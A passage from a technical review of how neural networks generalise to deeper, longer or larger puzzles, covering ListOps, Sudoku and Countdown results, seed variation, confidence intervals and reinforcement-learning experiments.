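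This unevenness strengthens the conclusion in the ListOps calculation. Doubling the steps in an expression squares its chance of success. If some expressions are easier than others, the average of those squares is at least the square of the average chance, so the predicted success rate would be 0.992 or higher.

The calculation rules out accumulated errors as the explanation, but it doesn't identify the actual cause. The model may be unable to follow a sixth level of nesting, or something else about the deeper expressions may have caused its mistakes.

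If the score counts only the final ListOps digit, *q*^*k* underestimates accuracy, because some mistakes don't change the result. For very long expressions, accuracy should level off at the guessing rate instead of falling to zero.

### Half the cells right and no grid solved

Freinschlag and colleagues also tested their own model, which had trained only on 9×9 grids, on 216 Sudokus of size 16×16. It filled 51.95% of the blank cells correctly but solved none of the grids. If errors were independent, a model would need to fill 99.3% of blank cells correctly to solve half of all grids with 100 blanks. A model that solved about half the grids and got every blank cell wrong in the others could also have 52% cell accuracy, and only the solved-grid rate distinguishes that model from the one tested.

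Freinschlag and colleagues rightly say that their model's score of 52% is much better than the 6.25% expected from picking one of 16 symbols at random. A fairer comparison is with a solver that rules out every symbol already visible in the cell's row, column or box and guesses among the rest.

How well this works depends on how full the grid is. Each wrong symbol appears somewhere in the cell's row, column and box in the finished solution. For 6 of the 15 wrong symbols, two of those appearances are the same cell, so there are two chances to see the symbol among the clues. For the other 9 there are three. If a share *f* of cells is filled at random, the average number of wrong symbols left is

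6(1 − *f*)² + 9(1 − *f*)³

With half the cells filled, this comes to about 2.6, and guessing among the remaining symbols succeeds about 34% of the time. That rate is about 23% with 40% of cells filled, and 50% with 60% filled. So 52% would be impressive on sparse grids, but no better than guessing after one round of crossing out on grids that are about 60% full. Freinschlag and colleagues say the puzzles vary in difficulty but don't give clue counts, so only the comparison with chance is firm.

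### Seeds that agree in training and differ outside it

A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random starting weights and the random order of its data. Runs that differ only in their seed often perform similarly on familiar puzzles but very differently on harder ones. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018), all 50 seeds scored above 99% on the standard test, but on longer inputs the standard deviation of their scores was about 21 percentage points. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found large differences between seeds for transformers adding numbers longer than those in training.

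Chowdhury and Caragea found that ListOps accuracy could vary widely between training runs of Ordered Memory, a recurrent network with a memory designed for nested structure. The median of three runs was decent, but one run did very badly on long expressions, so they trained ten. On expressions of depth 8 to 10, after training up to depth 6, the ten runs averaged 99.94% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, the same ten averaged 61.85% with a standard deviation of 29.1 points. Runs that agree on one kind of harder puzzle can therefore still disagree on another.

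Averages can mislead here because the runs may fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds, using lengths up to 35, and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, one cluster of runs generalised well and another poorly, so the mean could fall between the clusters, where there were few runs.

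Exact match could in theory create such clusters by itself, because a small change in *q* makes a large difference to *q*^*k*. Over 40 steps, a per-step accuracy of 95% gives an exact match rate of 13%, while 99% gives 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any token of the correct answer, and the clusters remained.

They suggest reporting the share of runs that succeed separately from the average score of the successful runs. This takes more than a few seeds, because if half of all runs succeed, three runs with different seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time.

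Altabaa and colleagues count a model as generalising if any one run does, which suits their question of whether training can find a general solution at all. Reporting only the best seed doesn't show how likely a run is to find one. On one bracket-matching task with unlimited nesting, only one run in 135 did (one seed of five in one of 27 configurations), so another run would be unlikely to do the same.

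### Small test sets, missing runs and unfinished answers

A score on a finite test set estimates the true success rate, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with that score. Freinschlag and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 3.84/(*n* + 3.84) when a model solves none of *n* puzzles. The model solved none of their 216 grids of size 16×16, which gives an upper limit of 1.75%, and none of their 42 grids of size 25×25, which gives an upper limit of 8.4%.

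The ListOps drop is far too large for sampling error to explain. Kim and No tested 1,000 expressions at depth 5, which gives an interval of about 99.0% to 99.8% for accuracy. They don't say how many they tested at depth 6, but their scores at depths 6 and 7 are all consistent with sets of 300. If the depth 6 set was that size, the interval around its 33% score is about 28% to 39%.

These intervals account only for the random choice of test puzzles. HRM's 63.5% comes from 422,786 puzzles, so its interval is less than a third of a percentage point wide, but training HRM again could change the score by much more.

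Park and colleagues trained three seeds per model size and discarded unstable runs, which left two each for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Their small models sometimes got stuck at the 0.1 reward for correct formatting. The published averages therefore describe only successful runs. If the discarded 1.5-billion run had scored zero on five-number puzzles, the average pass@32 would be 45% instead of 68%. On six-number puzzles they evaluated one seed per model, so the "± 0.00" beside those scores does not measure variation between runs.

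An answer that hits the token limit normally counts as wrong. Excluding these answers would skew the score, because the puzzles the model finishes within the limit tend to be the easier ones. Cut-off answers are also not always close to correct. Park and colleagues observed that their untrained models kept guessing until they ran out of tokens. The share of cut-off answers at each difficulty and a second run with a higher limit give a better idea of how much the limit affects the score. The role of the token limit is more disputed in tests of large language models.

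### What to report

A result that readers can judge might look like this (the figures are invented):

We trained with ten seeds and discarded no runs. We scored answers by exact match on the final digit. On 1,000 new expressions at depth 5, every run scored at least 99%. On 1,000 expressions at depth 7, which had 1.8 times as many operations on average, six runs scored above 90% and four scored below 20%. No answer reached the token limit.

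From this, a reader can work out that accumulated errors alone would have left accuracy at about 98% at depth 7 (0.99^1.8), and that the four weak runs failed for some other reason. A Sudoku report would also need the percentage of grids solved, the accuracy on blank cells and the number of clues. For sampled answers, it would need the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If the researchers selected or dropped any runs, they should give their selection rule and the scores of the runs they left out.

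## ListOps: testing deeper, longer and wider expressions

A solver that follows the brackets in a ListOps expression can use the same method at any depth, though deeper expressions take longer. Researchers have mostly tested harder expressions on small networks designed for nested inputs. These networks differ in how much of the bracket-following is built in and how much they have to learn.

### What the parse tree is worth

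An expression's parse tree records which symbols belong to which list. When Nangia and Bowman introduced the puzzle in 2018, networks that received the correct tree solved nearly every expression. An ordinary recurrent network, which reads the symbols from left to right and updates a fixed-size memory after each one, did much worse. Networks that had to infer the tree did worse still.

Chowdhury and Caragea later measured this gap outside the training range. They compared two networks that used the same small component to merge two vectors into one and differed only in the order of merging. One merged the symbols from left to right, and the other followed the correct tree. Both trained on expressions of at most 100 tokens. On the original test set, which mostly stays within that length, the left-to-right network scored 84% and the other 99.95%. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, where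 guessing gets about 10%, the left-to-right network scored 15% and the other 100%.

A learned merging step can therefore run hundreds of times without going wrong, as long as something else supplies the merge order. Getting a network to find that order itself is harder.

### The Neural Data Router

Csordás and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a modified transformer, the Neural Data Router. In an ordinary transformer, every layer transforms every position, which is awkward for nested expressions because a MIN that contains another list must stay unchanged until that list has been evaluated. Each layer also has its own weights, so a transformer that has learned to compute MAX in its third layer can't necessarily do so in its seventh.

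The Neural Data Router uses the same weights in every layer, so every operation is available at every step. It also needs at least as many layers as the expression has levels. To let a position wait, each layer has a copy gate. If *h* is the position's current state and *u* is the new state that the layer proposes, the result is

*g* × *u* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

The layer copies the old state when the gate value *g* is near 0 and replaces it when *g* is near 1. The network computes *g* from what the position has just gathered from other positions, so it can learn to keep the gate closed until the arguments are ready. Training starts with the gates almost closed (*g* is about 0.05).

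The second change is to attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others. An operator should attend to its own arguments and not to similar digits elsewhere. In what Csordás and colleagues call geometric attention, the weight on a position is the probability that it matches multiplied by the probability that no closer position does. If three positions at increasing distances have match probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their attention weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. The nearest good match therefore gets much more attention than an equally good match farther away.

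A further term depends only on whether the other position is to the left or the right, so the network can learn to attend in one direction from a given position. The network never uses position numbers, so a longer expression doesn't introduce any that were absent from training.

Csordás and colleagues inspected a trained network as it evaluated a SUMMOD with five arguments. The first argument was this list:

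MED(MIN(1, 7, 4, MAX(2, 4, 0, 8, 9)), 7)

The others were the digits 5, 0 and 7 and a second MED with the arguments 8, 5 and 8. At step 0, the arguments of MAX and of the second MED attend to their operators. Both lists contain only digits, so they are ready. Three of MIN's arguments are ready as well, but the fourth is the unfinished MAX. At step 1 the network copies 9 to the position of MAX, and at step 2 it copies 8 to the position of the second MED. At step 3 the 9 begins to count as an argument of MIN, and by step 6 the position of MIN has received a 1. The first MED then collects 1 and 7, whose median is 4. The final sum is 4 + 5 + 8 + 0 + 7 = 24, so the answer is 4. This is close to how a person would do it, with independent branches handled in parallel.

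The network trained on expressions with dependency depths of 1 to 5, where dependency depth counts only the levels that affect the answer. On depths 7 and 8, it scored 99%. A plain transformer scored 74%, one with relative positions 79%, and an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) 71%. A version with the copy gate but ordinary attention scored 90%. Every model scored at least 98% on new expressions from the training range. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the expression in both directions, fell from about 100% on that range to 57% on the deeper expressions, a drop far too large to come from small errors adding up.

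The result is good evidence of generalisation to deeper expressions, but only over a narrow range. The test adds two or three levels of nesting, and no expression has more than 50 tokens.

### Tree-building networks

Another approach is to have the network build the tree step by step. It starts with one vector per symbol, scores every adjacent pair, and merges the best-scoring pair into a single vector. It repeats this until one vector is left, then reads the answer from that vector. In MAX(2, MIN(3, 8)), it should merge the symbols of the MIN list before combining the result with the rest. The training data label each expression only with its final answer, so the network has to learn from these answers which merges to prefer.

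A network that keeps only the best merge at each step can't undo an early mistake. One such network reached 38% accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens. Chowdhury and Caragea's beam tree recursion keeps the five best partial trees instead, then averages the vectors they produce, weighted by each tree's score. This raised accuracy to 87%.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) soon followed this with *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, which separates the scoring from the merging to save memory. The network scores each pair using only the first 64 numbers of each vector, and it merges only the pairs it selects. Memory use on expressions of this length fell from 27 GB to 2.8 GB, and accuracy also rose, to 99.3%.

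To test depth by itself, Chowdhury and Caragea trained the original version and several other networks on expressions with at most 6 levels, 100 tokens and 5 arguments per list. They then tested on 8 to 10 levels without raising the other two limits, and separately on longer and wider expressions. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Network | 8–10 levels | 900–1,000 tokens | 10 arguments | 15 arguments |
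|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the correct tree | 99.95 | 99.8 | 76.95 | 77.1 |
| Beam tree recursion | 99.95 | 99.9 | 75.35 | 72.05 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.95 | 96.4 | 79.95 | 77.55 |
| CRvNN | 99.9 | 98.9 | 65.7 | 43.4 |
| Neural Data Router | 96.7 | 22.1 | 65.65 | 64.6 |

CRvNN is an earlier tree-building network that makes partial merges instead of all-or-nothing ones. The figures are medians of three runs, except the Neural Data Router's, which are the best of three. The Neural Data Router also trained on a million expressions of at most 50 tokens, instead of 100,000 of at most 100, because it had struggled on the smaller set. The medians also don't show the wide variation, mentioned earlier, between Ordered Memory's runs on the longest expressions. Beam tree recursion was steadier, averaging 98% on those expressions over ten runs.

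Testing only depth would have made all five networks look successful. But the Neural Data Router's score falls from 97% on deeper expressions to 22% on long ones. Its 24 layers may be too few for the long expressions, which have up to 20 levels. In the example above, getting from the value of MAX to the value of MIN took about five steps. But a run with 48 layers scored 20% on the long expressions, so a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation.

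Every network had trouble with wide lists, including the one given the correct tree. That network doesn't have to parse the expression, so its errors must come from the merging step, which adds one argument at a time to a partly processed list. Ordered Memory, which wasn't given the tree, did slightly better.

MED may be the main cause of the errors. For MAX, MIN and SUMMOD, the network only has to keep one digit as it moves through the list (the largest so far, the smallest so far, or the last digit of the running total). For MED, it has to store much of the list until the bracket closes. Ignoring order, there are 2,002 possible collections of five digits and 92,378 of ten, so a merging step that learned to handle five digits may well fail on ten. Breaking down the scores by operation would show whether this explanation is right.

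### Training on three levels and testing on five

In a more recent study, depth was a much bigger obstacle than width. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) proposes a network that merges the first symbol with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, without identifying the expression's tree structure. It then merges neighbouring results in the same way until one vector is left. A 40-token expression takes six rounds of merging and a 200-token expression takes eight.

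This fixed order would not affect the result if merging were associative, as addition is: (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). The design therefore encourages the network to learn a roughly associative merging step. This is hard on ListOps because the pairs cut across brackets, so a vector may have to represent a fragment such as "8), MIN(3", which ends one list and starts another.

Pert and colleagues trained on up to a million expressions with 5 to 40 tokens, at most 3 levels and at most 9 arguments per list. They then raised the limits on depth, width and length in different combinations. Here are the accuracies in per cent for 21 to 40 tokens, a length that the networks had seen in training:

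| Network | 3 levels, 9 arguments | 3 levels, 14 arguments | 5 levels, 9 arguments | 5 levels, 14 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIR | 94.3 | 88.5 | 45.5 | 53.1 |
| Balanced tree | 88.0 | 86.9 | 46.5 | 53.7 |
| Log-Depth Recurrent Unit | 81.9 | 79.4 | 42.8 | 49.3 |
| Transformer (ALiBi) | 85.1 | 81.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| LSTM | 79.3 | 78.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The balanced tree merges in the same fixed order as the Log-Depth Recurrent Unit, but with the merging component that Chowdhury and Caragea used. Recursion in Recursion (RIR) builds its own trees within short chunks and combines the chunks in a fixed order. ALiBi is a position encoding that makes a transformer attend less to distant tokens.

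Each network's score falls by 35 to 49 points when five levels are allowed, but by at most 6 when 14 arguments are allowed. The networks that did best on three levels are barely ahead on five. The numbers in the column headings are upper limits, so the five-level sets also contain shallower expressions, and scores on expressions with exactly five levels are probably lower still. The 14-argument sets likewise contain narrower expressions, and a 40-token expression has little room for lists of 10 to 14 arguments, so the width test may be mild.

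Training on more expressions from the same range hardly improved accuracy on deeper nesting. Going from 100,000 to a million training expressions raised the Log-Depth Recurrent Unit's accuracy from 57% to 82% on three levels of nesting, but only from 41% to 43% on five. RIR's accuracy rose from 65% to 94% on three levels, but only from 45.2% to 45.5% on five.

Length caused a different kind of failure. With three levels and nine arguments, RIR dropped from 94% at 21 to 40 tokens to 79% at 61 to 80. A transformer with sinusoidal encoding, which gives each position number a fixed pattern, went from 90% at 21 to 40 tokens to 11% at 41 to 60. That is about as good as guessing, and it happened as soon as the expressions contained position numbers absent from training. (The averages that Pert and colleagues report in their main table include the training lengths, so the separate length ranges are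 more informative.)

They also tried adding a penalty during training whenever the merging step was not associative, and concluded that it helps. The evidence is weak. Penalty strengths of 0.25, 1 and 5 gave average accuracies of 76% to 77% on three levels, while strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2 gave 65% to 67%. A real effect would be unlikely to appear and disappear repeatedly as the strength increases. With one run per strength, it looks more as if training has two typical outcomes and each run reaches one of them by chance.

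Two differences might explain why depth mattered so little to the tree-building networks and so much here. None of the networks that Pert and colleagues tested lets the brackets determine the whole order of merging. The training ranges also differ, since Chowdhury and Caragea trained on six levels and Pert and colleagues on three.

### A transformer that counts brackets

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, trained on only two levels and got every test expression right at depths of up to 30. Their model is a looped transformer. Each pass through its single layer evaluates all the innermost lists and leaves the rest of the expression alone, so the depth falls by one. A pass works as follows:

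1. The model moves along the expression and keeps a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. It does the same from the other end, and keeps the larger count at each position.
2. It selects the positions with the highest count in the whole expression. These are the innermost lists, including their brackets. A hard mask hides everything else from the next two steps.
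3. Within each selected list, attention adds up the symbols at the operator's position. The result records how many of each symbol the list contains, but not their order.
4. A small network converts these counts into a digit, like a look-up table.
5. The digit replaces the operator, and the rest of the list becomes blank. Positions outside the mask keep their old contents.

The model stops when no brackets remain. Take MAX(MIN(8, 3, 5), SUMMOD(4, 7, 6)), which has a depth of 2. In the model's notation the operator comes after its opening bracket, and a blank follows each closing bracket to keep neighbouring lists apart. The counts are underneath:

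```
(  MAX  (  MIN  8  3  5  )  _  (  SUMMOD  4  7  6  )  _  )  _
1   1   2   2   2  2  2  2  1  2    2     2  2  2  2  1  1  0
```

The highest count is 2, so the mask selects the MIN list and the SUMMOD list. The blank between them has a count of 1, which is how the model can tell that they are two lists and not one. It evaluates both in the same pass. MIN(8, 3, 5) is 3, and SUMMOD(4, 7, 6) is 7, the last digit of 17. Leaving out the blanks, the expression is now

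```
(  MAX  3  7  )
```

Every position now has a count of 1, so the second pass selects the whole list. It replaces MAX with 7 and erases the brackets, and the model stops with the answer 7. A third level of nesting would have added one more pass.

Ito and colleagues trained a 4,416-parameter model on ListOps from random starting values with ten seeds, first on expressions of depth 1 and then on depths 1 and 2 together. Nine of the ten runs reached an exact solution. The test had 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, and the model solved all 2,800. The longest had 41,389 tokens, and memory limits prevented deeper tests.

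The 2,800 answers alone are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.14%. But we also know that the model rounds its values to whole symbols after every pass, so small inaccuracies can't build up. Ito and colleagues prove that a hand-built version for true-or-false formulas is correct at any depth. The proof doesn't formally cover the trained ListOps model, but the same reasoning suggests that the trained model would work beyond depth 30.

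### What the model learned and what was built in

The model has only 4,416 parameters, so there was little left to learn. The published layer sizes imply that 4,240 of these belong to the look-up network, 160 determine which symbols pass information to which, and 16, one for each symbol, determine what the running count adds or subtracts. The model has to learn that the count should rise by 1 at an opening bracket, fall by 1 at a closing bracket and stay the same at every other symbol.

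The training set also contained every possible input to the look-up network. Lists have two or three arguments, so there are 4 × (100 + 1,000) = 4,400 expressions of depth 1, and the model trained on all of them. An expression of depth 30 is evaluated as a series of such lists, so the model only has to repeat calculations it has practised in the right order, and most of that order is built in.

The architecture keeps the running count, selects the maximum, separates the lists, preserves everything outside the mask and determines when to stop. Training also helps by setting the number of passes to the depth of each expression and using a target with the answer at the outermost operator and blanks everywhere else. When Ito and colleagues replaced their method of training through the rounding steps with a softer one, training became less stable and often failed to reach the exact solution.

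These choices restrict what the model can do. It needs an explicit bracket around every operation. Because the attention step discards order, the look-up network couldn't distinguish 7 − 3 from 3 − 7, though this doesn't matter for the four ListOps operations. The limit of three arguments is more serious, because other networks did badly on wide lists. Ito and colleagues suggest splitting longer lists into smaller ones, which adds depth. That works for MAX, MIN and SUMMOD, but taking the median of the parts' medians doesn't generally give the median of the whole list. A larger look-up network could handle wider lists, but the number of cases it has to learn grows quickly.

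The experiment shows that ordinary gradient training can find an exact procedure when the architecture already has the right structure. This matters because many networks that could represent a correct procedure never learn it. The experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose transformer would discover bracket counting, masking and repetition from the same examples.

### The comparison models

Ito and colleagues ran that comparison too. They trained standard looped transformers on the same expressions with three kinds of position encoding, and even told them the correct number of passes at test time. These are the accuracies on ListOps:

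| Position encoding | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| RoPE | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| FIRE | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Errors accumulating over more operations can't explain the drop at depth 3. With at most three arguments per list, an expression of depth 3 has at most 13 operations, and one of depth 2 has at least two. Even with 6.5 times as many operations, an accuracy of 0.97 at depth 2 would fall only to 0.97^6.5 ≈ 0.82. The collapse one level beyond training resembles that of Kim and No's masked diffusion model.

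Still, each row of the table describes a single run. Ito and colleagues trained five seeds per encoding and kept those that reached 95% on both training depths, which left one per encoding. The others hadn't finished learning the training depths within the fixed number of epochs. The transformers also used the same settings as the bracket-counting model, including a learning rate of 0.01, which is high for a standard transformer, so better-tuned ones might do better. The researchers claim only that every run that learned the training depths failed on deeper expressions.

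They also trained CRvNN, the tree-building network with partial merges. It has 521,611 parameters, about 118 times as many as their own model. Over five seeds it averaged 96% at depth 2, 67% at depth 3, 30% at depth 5 and 17% at depth 10. Yet the same architecture scored 99.9% on depths 8 to 10 in Chowdhury and Caragea's test, where it had trained on much longer expressions with up to six levels.

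A network trained only on expressions two levels deep can solve them with a two-stage rule, which evaluates the inner lists and then the outer one. Nothing in the training set favours a rule that repeats indefinitely. With six levels, one repeated rule may be easier to learn than six separate stages. Two levels may be enough for the bracket-counting model because its design already includes the repetition, so it can't learn a two-stage rule.

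This explanation is only a guess, because the two CRvNN experiments also differ in the amount of training data and the number of arguments. Training both architectures on two, three, four, five and six levels, with everything else fixed, would test it directly.

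## Countdown: testing more numbers, new targets and new solution shapes

In Countdown, unlike ListOps, the solver has to find the calculation, and every extra number adds many more possible calculations. A model trained on small sets of numbers may therefore fail on larger sets even if it never makes an arithmetic mistake.

### How the number of candidates grows

Multiplying the numbers of orders, bracketings and choices of operation, as before, gives 192 written expressions for three numbers and almost 31 million for six. Many of these are the same calculation written differently. Park and colleagues count such expressions as one pattern, so multiplying their number of patterns by *n*!, the number of ways to order *n* numbers, gives an upper limit on the number of distinct calculations.

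| Numbers | Written expressions | Patterns | Distinct calculations (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 18 | 108 |
| 4 | 7,680 | 96 | 2,304 |
| 5 | 430,080 | 558 | 66,960 |
| 6 | 30,965,760 | 3,494 | 2,515,680 |

Another way to measure the problem is to count the states a search can pass through, where a state is the pool of numbers available at a given point. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* cites *Seemingly simple planning problems are computationally challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025), which proves that Countdown is NP-complete and gives an upper limit on the number of states. The limit for six numbers is over 5,400 times the limit for four.

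A short calculation gives about the same ratio. Six numbers form 15 pairs, and each pair can produce six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 90 possible first moves. The remaining five numbers allow 10 × 6 = 60 second moves. A six-number puzzle therefore contains up to 90 × 60 = 5,400 four-number puzzles.

These counts exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because a larger pool also offers more solutions. Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, found that as the pool grows, the chance that a target is reachable rises around a threshold, sharply in some versions of the game. NP-completeness concerns lists of any length, and an ordinary computer can try 2.5 million calculations in seconds. But a language model that writes out its attempts has to be selective about what it tries, because even 4,096 tokens have room for only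 a few hundred six-number expressions.

### New targets with the same number of inputs

Most published Countdown scores come from tests with new targets but the same number of inputs as in training. An early example is *Stream of Search* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which trained an autoregressive model on written-out searches so that it would learn to search. Ye and colleagues list its score on problems with four numbers as 54.2%, compared with 45.8% for their own autoregressive model, which was trained only on solutions. Written-out searches can take up to 60,000 tokens for five numbers.

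Ye and colleagues' masked diffusion model did much better without writing out any search. With 85 million parameters, it solved 91.5% of four-number puzzles and 46.6% of five-number puzzles. The autoregressive model of the same size solved 5.1% of the five-number puzzles.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reported 87.6% on four numbers and 44.4% on five with a model of only 6 million parameters. These scores are lower than Ye and colleagues' but come from a stricter checker, which rejects any equation that uses an unavailable number. When Yu and colleagues retrained the 6-million-parameter version of Ye and colleagues' model, it scored 5.8% on five numbers, compared with the 27.0% originally published. They attribute such differences to the checker. If they are right, most of the small model's original five-number "solutions" used unavailable numbers, though retraining may also have made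 some difference.

*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (Kornhardt, Chemseddine and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher accuracy on four numbers, 98.9%, with a diffusion model that can erase and replace its own mistakes. Each number is a single token rather than a series of digits, so the comparison with the other models is not exact.

The mistakes in these experiments suggest that autoregressive models have trouble planning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. One solution is (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). The first step, 97 − 40, gives 57, which is useful only if the next step makes 3 to divide it by. A model that picks its first step without planning the later ones can easily make the target unreachable.

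Ye and colleagues found that their autoregressive model got the arithmetic wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations. For the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, it wrote

51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64, 11 + 64 = 87

The first two equations are correct, but 11 + 64 is 75, not 87. A correct solution is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. The extra difficulty of third equations is too small to explain a jump from 7% to 49%. More likely, the earlier steps had already made the target unreachable, and the model wrote the target anyway because every solution in its training data ended with one. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise".

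In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also found that errors were concentrated in the last equation. They trained a transformer to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, which should encourage it to represent what comes later. Accuracy on new targets rose from 33.1% to 58.7%.

Yu and colleagues' model avoids early commitments in another way. It writes a complete answer, replaces most of it with random tokens, rebuilds it, and keeps the new version if it scores that version higher. For the numbers 9, 7, 13 and 21 and the target 89, its first draft contained two false equations and used 13 twice. The second draft replaced the whole plan with 9 × 13 = 117, 7 + 21 = 28, 117 − 28 = 89. Making the model accept every revision lowered its five-number accuracy from 44.4% to 24.0%.

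The new targets are probably not the main difficulty. On three-number puzzles with new targets, every model from Ye and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues scored at least 94%. These models also trained on five-number puzzles, so the steep fall in their scores at that size comes from the harder search and not from an unfamiliar size.

### Training on three and four numbers, testing on five and six

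Park and colleagues' reinforcement learning study does test larger puzzles. They began with the Qwen2.5 base models, which are general-purpose language models, and trained them with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same puzzle, usually four in this study. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

*A* = *r* − mean(*r*)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three answers score 0.1 for correct formatting and the fourth scores the full 1.0. The average is 0.325, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.675 and the others have −0.225 each. If all four score 0.1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

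This is a problem for a small model that rarely finds a solution. If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, a group of four contains at least one solution about 8% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 28%. Park and colleagues therefore started the smallest model with groups of sixteen and switched to four once it had begun to solve puzzles.

The choice of training puzzles also mattered. When the smallest model was trained only on three-number puzzles, none of three runs got beyond the formatting reward. All three runs succeeded when it was trained only on four-number puzzles, but all three failed when the four-number patterns that turned out to be hardest were removed. At least for this model, then, the easier training sets produced no solver to test on larger puzzles.

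With both sizes and all patterns in the training set, the models improved greatly, including on puzzles larger than any in that set. These are the scores before and after training:

| Model | Score | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | pass@32 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.93 | 0.02 → 0.68 | 0.01 → 0.41 |
| 1.5B | average accuracy | 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.82 | 0.00 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
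| 3B | pass@32 | 0.66 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.45 |
| 3B | average accuracy | 0.05 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.18 |
| 7B | pass@32 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.36 → 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.75 | 0.02 → 0.45 |
| 7B | average accuracy | 0.10 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.86 | 0.00 → 0.46 | 0.00 → 0.17 |

Reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers took the models from solving almost no five-number puzzles to solving at least two thirds of them in 32 attempts. This is length generalisation with respect to the reinforcement learning stage, though the text that Qwen2.5 trained on before that stage no doubt contained longer sums.

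The average accuracies show that this skill is unreliable. The smallest model failed every attempt at 59% of the six-number puzzles and got only about a quarter of its answers right on the rest (0.10/0.41). The largest model got about 38% of its answers right on the six-number puzzles it solved at least once. These scores come from a single training run per model size.

Learning the answer format explains little of the improvement. Park and colleagues also trained the smallest model on the same puzzles by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions, here correctly formatted answers. Its pass@32 was 0.82 on four numbers but only 0.33 on five, compared with 0.93 and 0.68 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also let the model write out attempts before answering, which this version of supervised training did not, so the comparison doesn't show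 whether the gain came from the training method or from writing out attempts.

### Solution shapes absent from training

To study which solutions the models find, Park and colleagues draw each expression as a tree. The operation that comes last in the calculation is at the top, or root, and the numbers are at the ends of the branches. A label such as [3] + [1] gives the root operation and how many numbers are on each side of it. The expression 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3 has this label, because their standard form puts the larger part of a sum first. Here are three patterns with four numbers:

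```
   balanced             left-heavy           right-heavy
   [2] × [2]            [3] ÷ [1]            [1] ÷ [3]
(A + B) × (C − D)      (A/B − C)/D          A/(B − C/D)

       ×                    ÷                    ÷
     /   \                /   \                /   \
    +     −              −     D              A     −
   / \   / \            / \                        / \
  A   B C   D          ÷   C                      B   ÷
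                      / \                            / \
                     A   B                          C   D
```

The test of compositional generalisation removes 15 patterns from the training puzzles: A/B + C and 14 related four-number patterns. Six of the 14 contain A/B + C directly, such as (A/B + C) × D. The other eight reduce to it after one step. For example, (A + B)/C + D has the form A/B + C once A + B is replaced by a single number.

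Park and colleagues then compared the smallest model before and after training, using 1,024 answers per test puzzle. Each pattern had ten puzzles, giving 10,240 answers. On the puzzles for A/B + C, the untrained model used that pattern correctly in 127 answers (about 1%) and the trained model in 5,631 (55%). For A/B + C/D, the count rose from 24 to 7,159. Other patterns barely improved. The trained model used (A/B + C)/D correctly only 21 times and A/(B − C) + D only 73 times. Some puzzles can also be solved with other patterns, so these figures are not solve rates.

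The untrained model already wrote all but a few of these patterns fairly often. It produced A/B + C − D over 7,000 times across the test set, nearly always on puzzles where it didn't help. So the model mostly learned when to use forms it could already produce, which is less impressive than inventing them but still a kind of compositional generalisation.

The model may also have had some practice with the held-out patterns during training, because the reward accepts any valid expression. For example, on a puzzle built from 12 × 1 + 5 = 17, the model also earns the reward for 12/1 + 5. Excluding every training puzzle that a held-out pattern can solve would rule this out.

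In a broader version of the test, Park and colleagues trained on a random half of all 114 patterns. The smallest model still produced 96% of the four-number patterns at least once. Compared with training on all 114 patterns, its average accuracy on four numbers fell from 0.82 to 0.68, and its pass@32 on five numbers fell from 0.68 to 0.52. Variety in the training set therefore helps with larger puzzles, but the model doesn't need to train on every pattern.

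### Why right-heavy expressions are harder

During training, the models mastered balanced patterns first, then left-heavy ones, and right-heavy ones last. The order was the same on five-number puzzles. It also held for a Qwen3 model and, after some practice with the answer format, for a Llama model.

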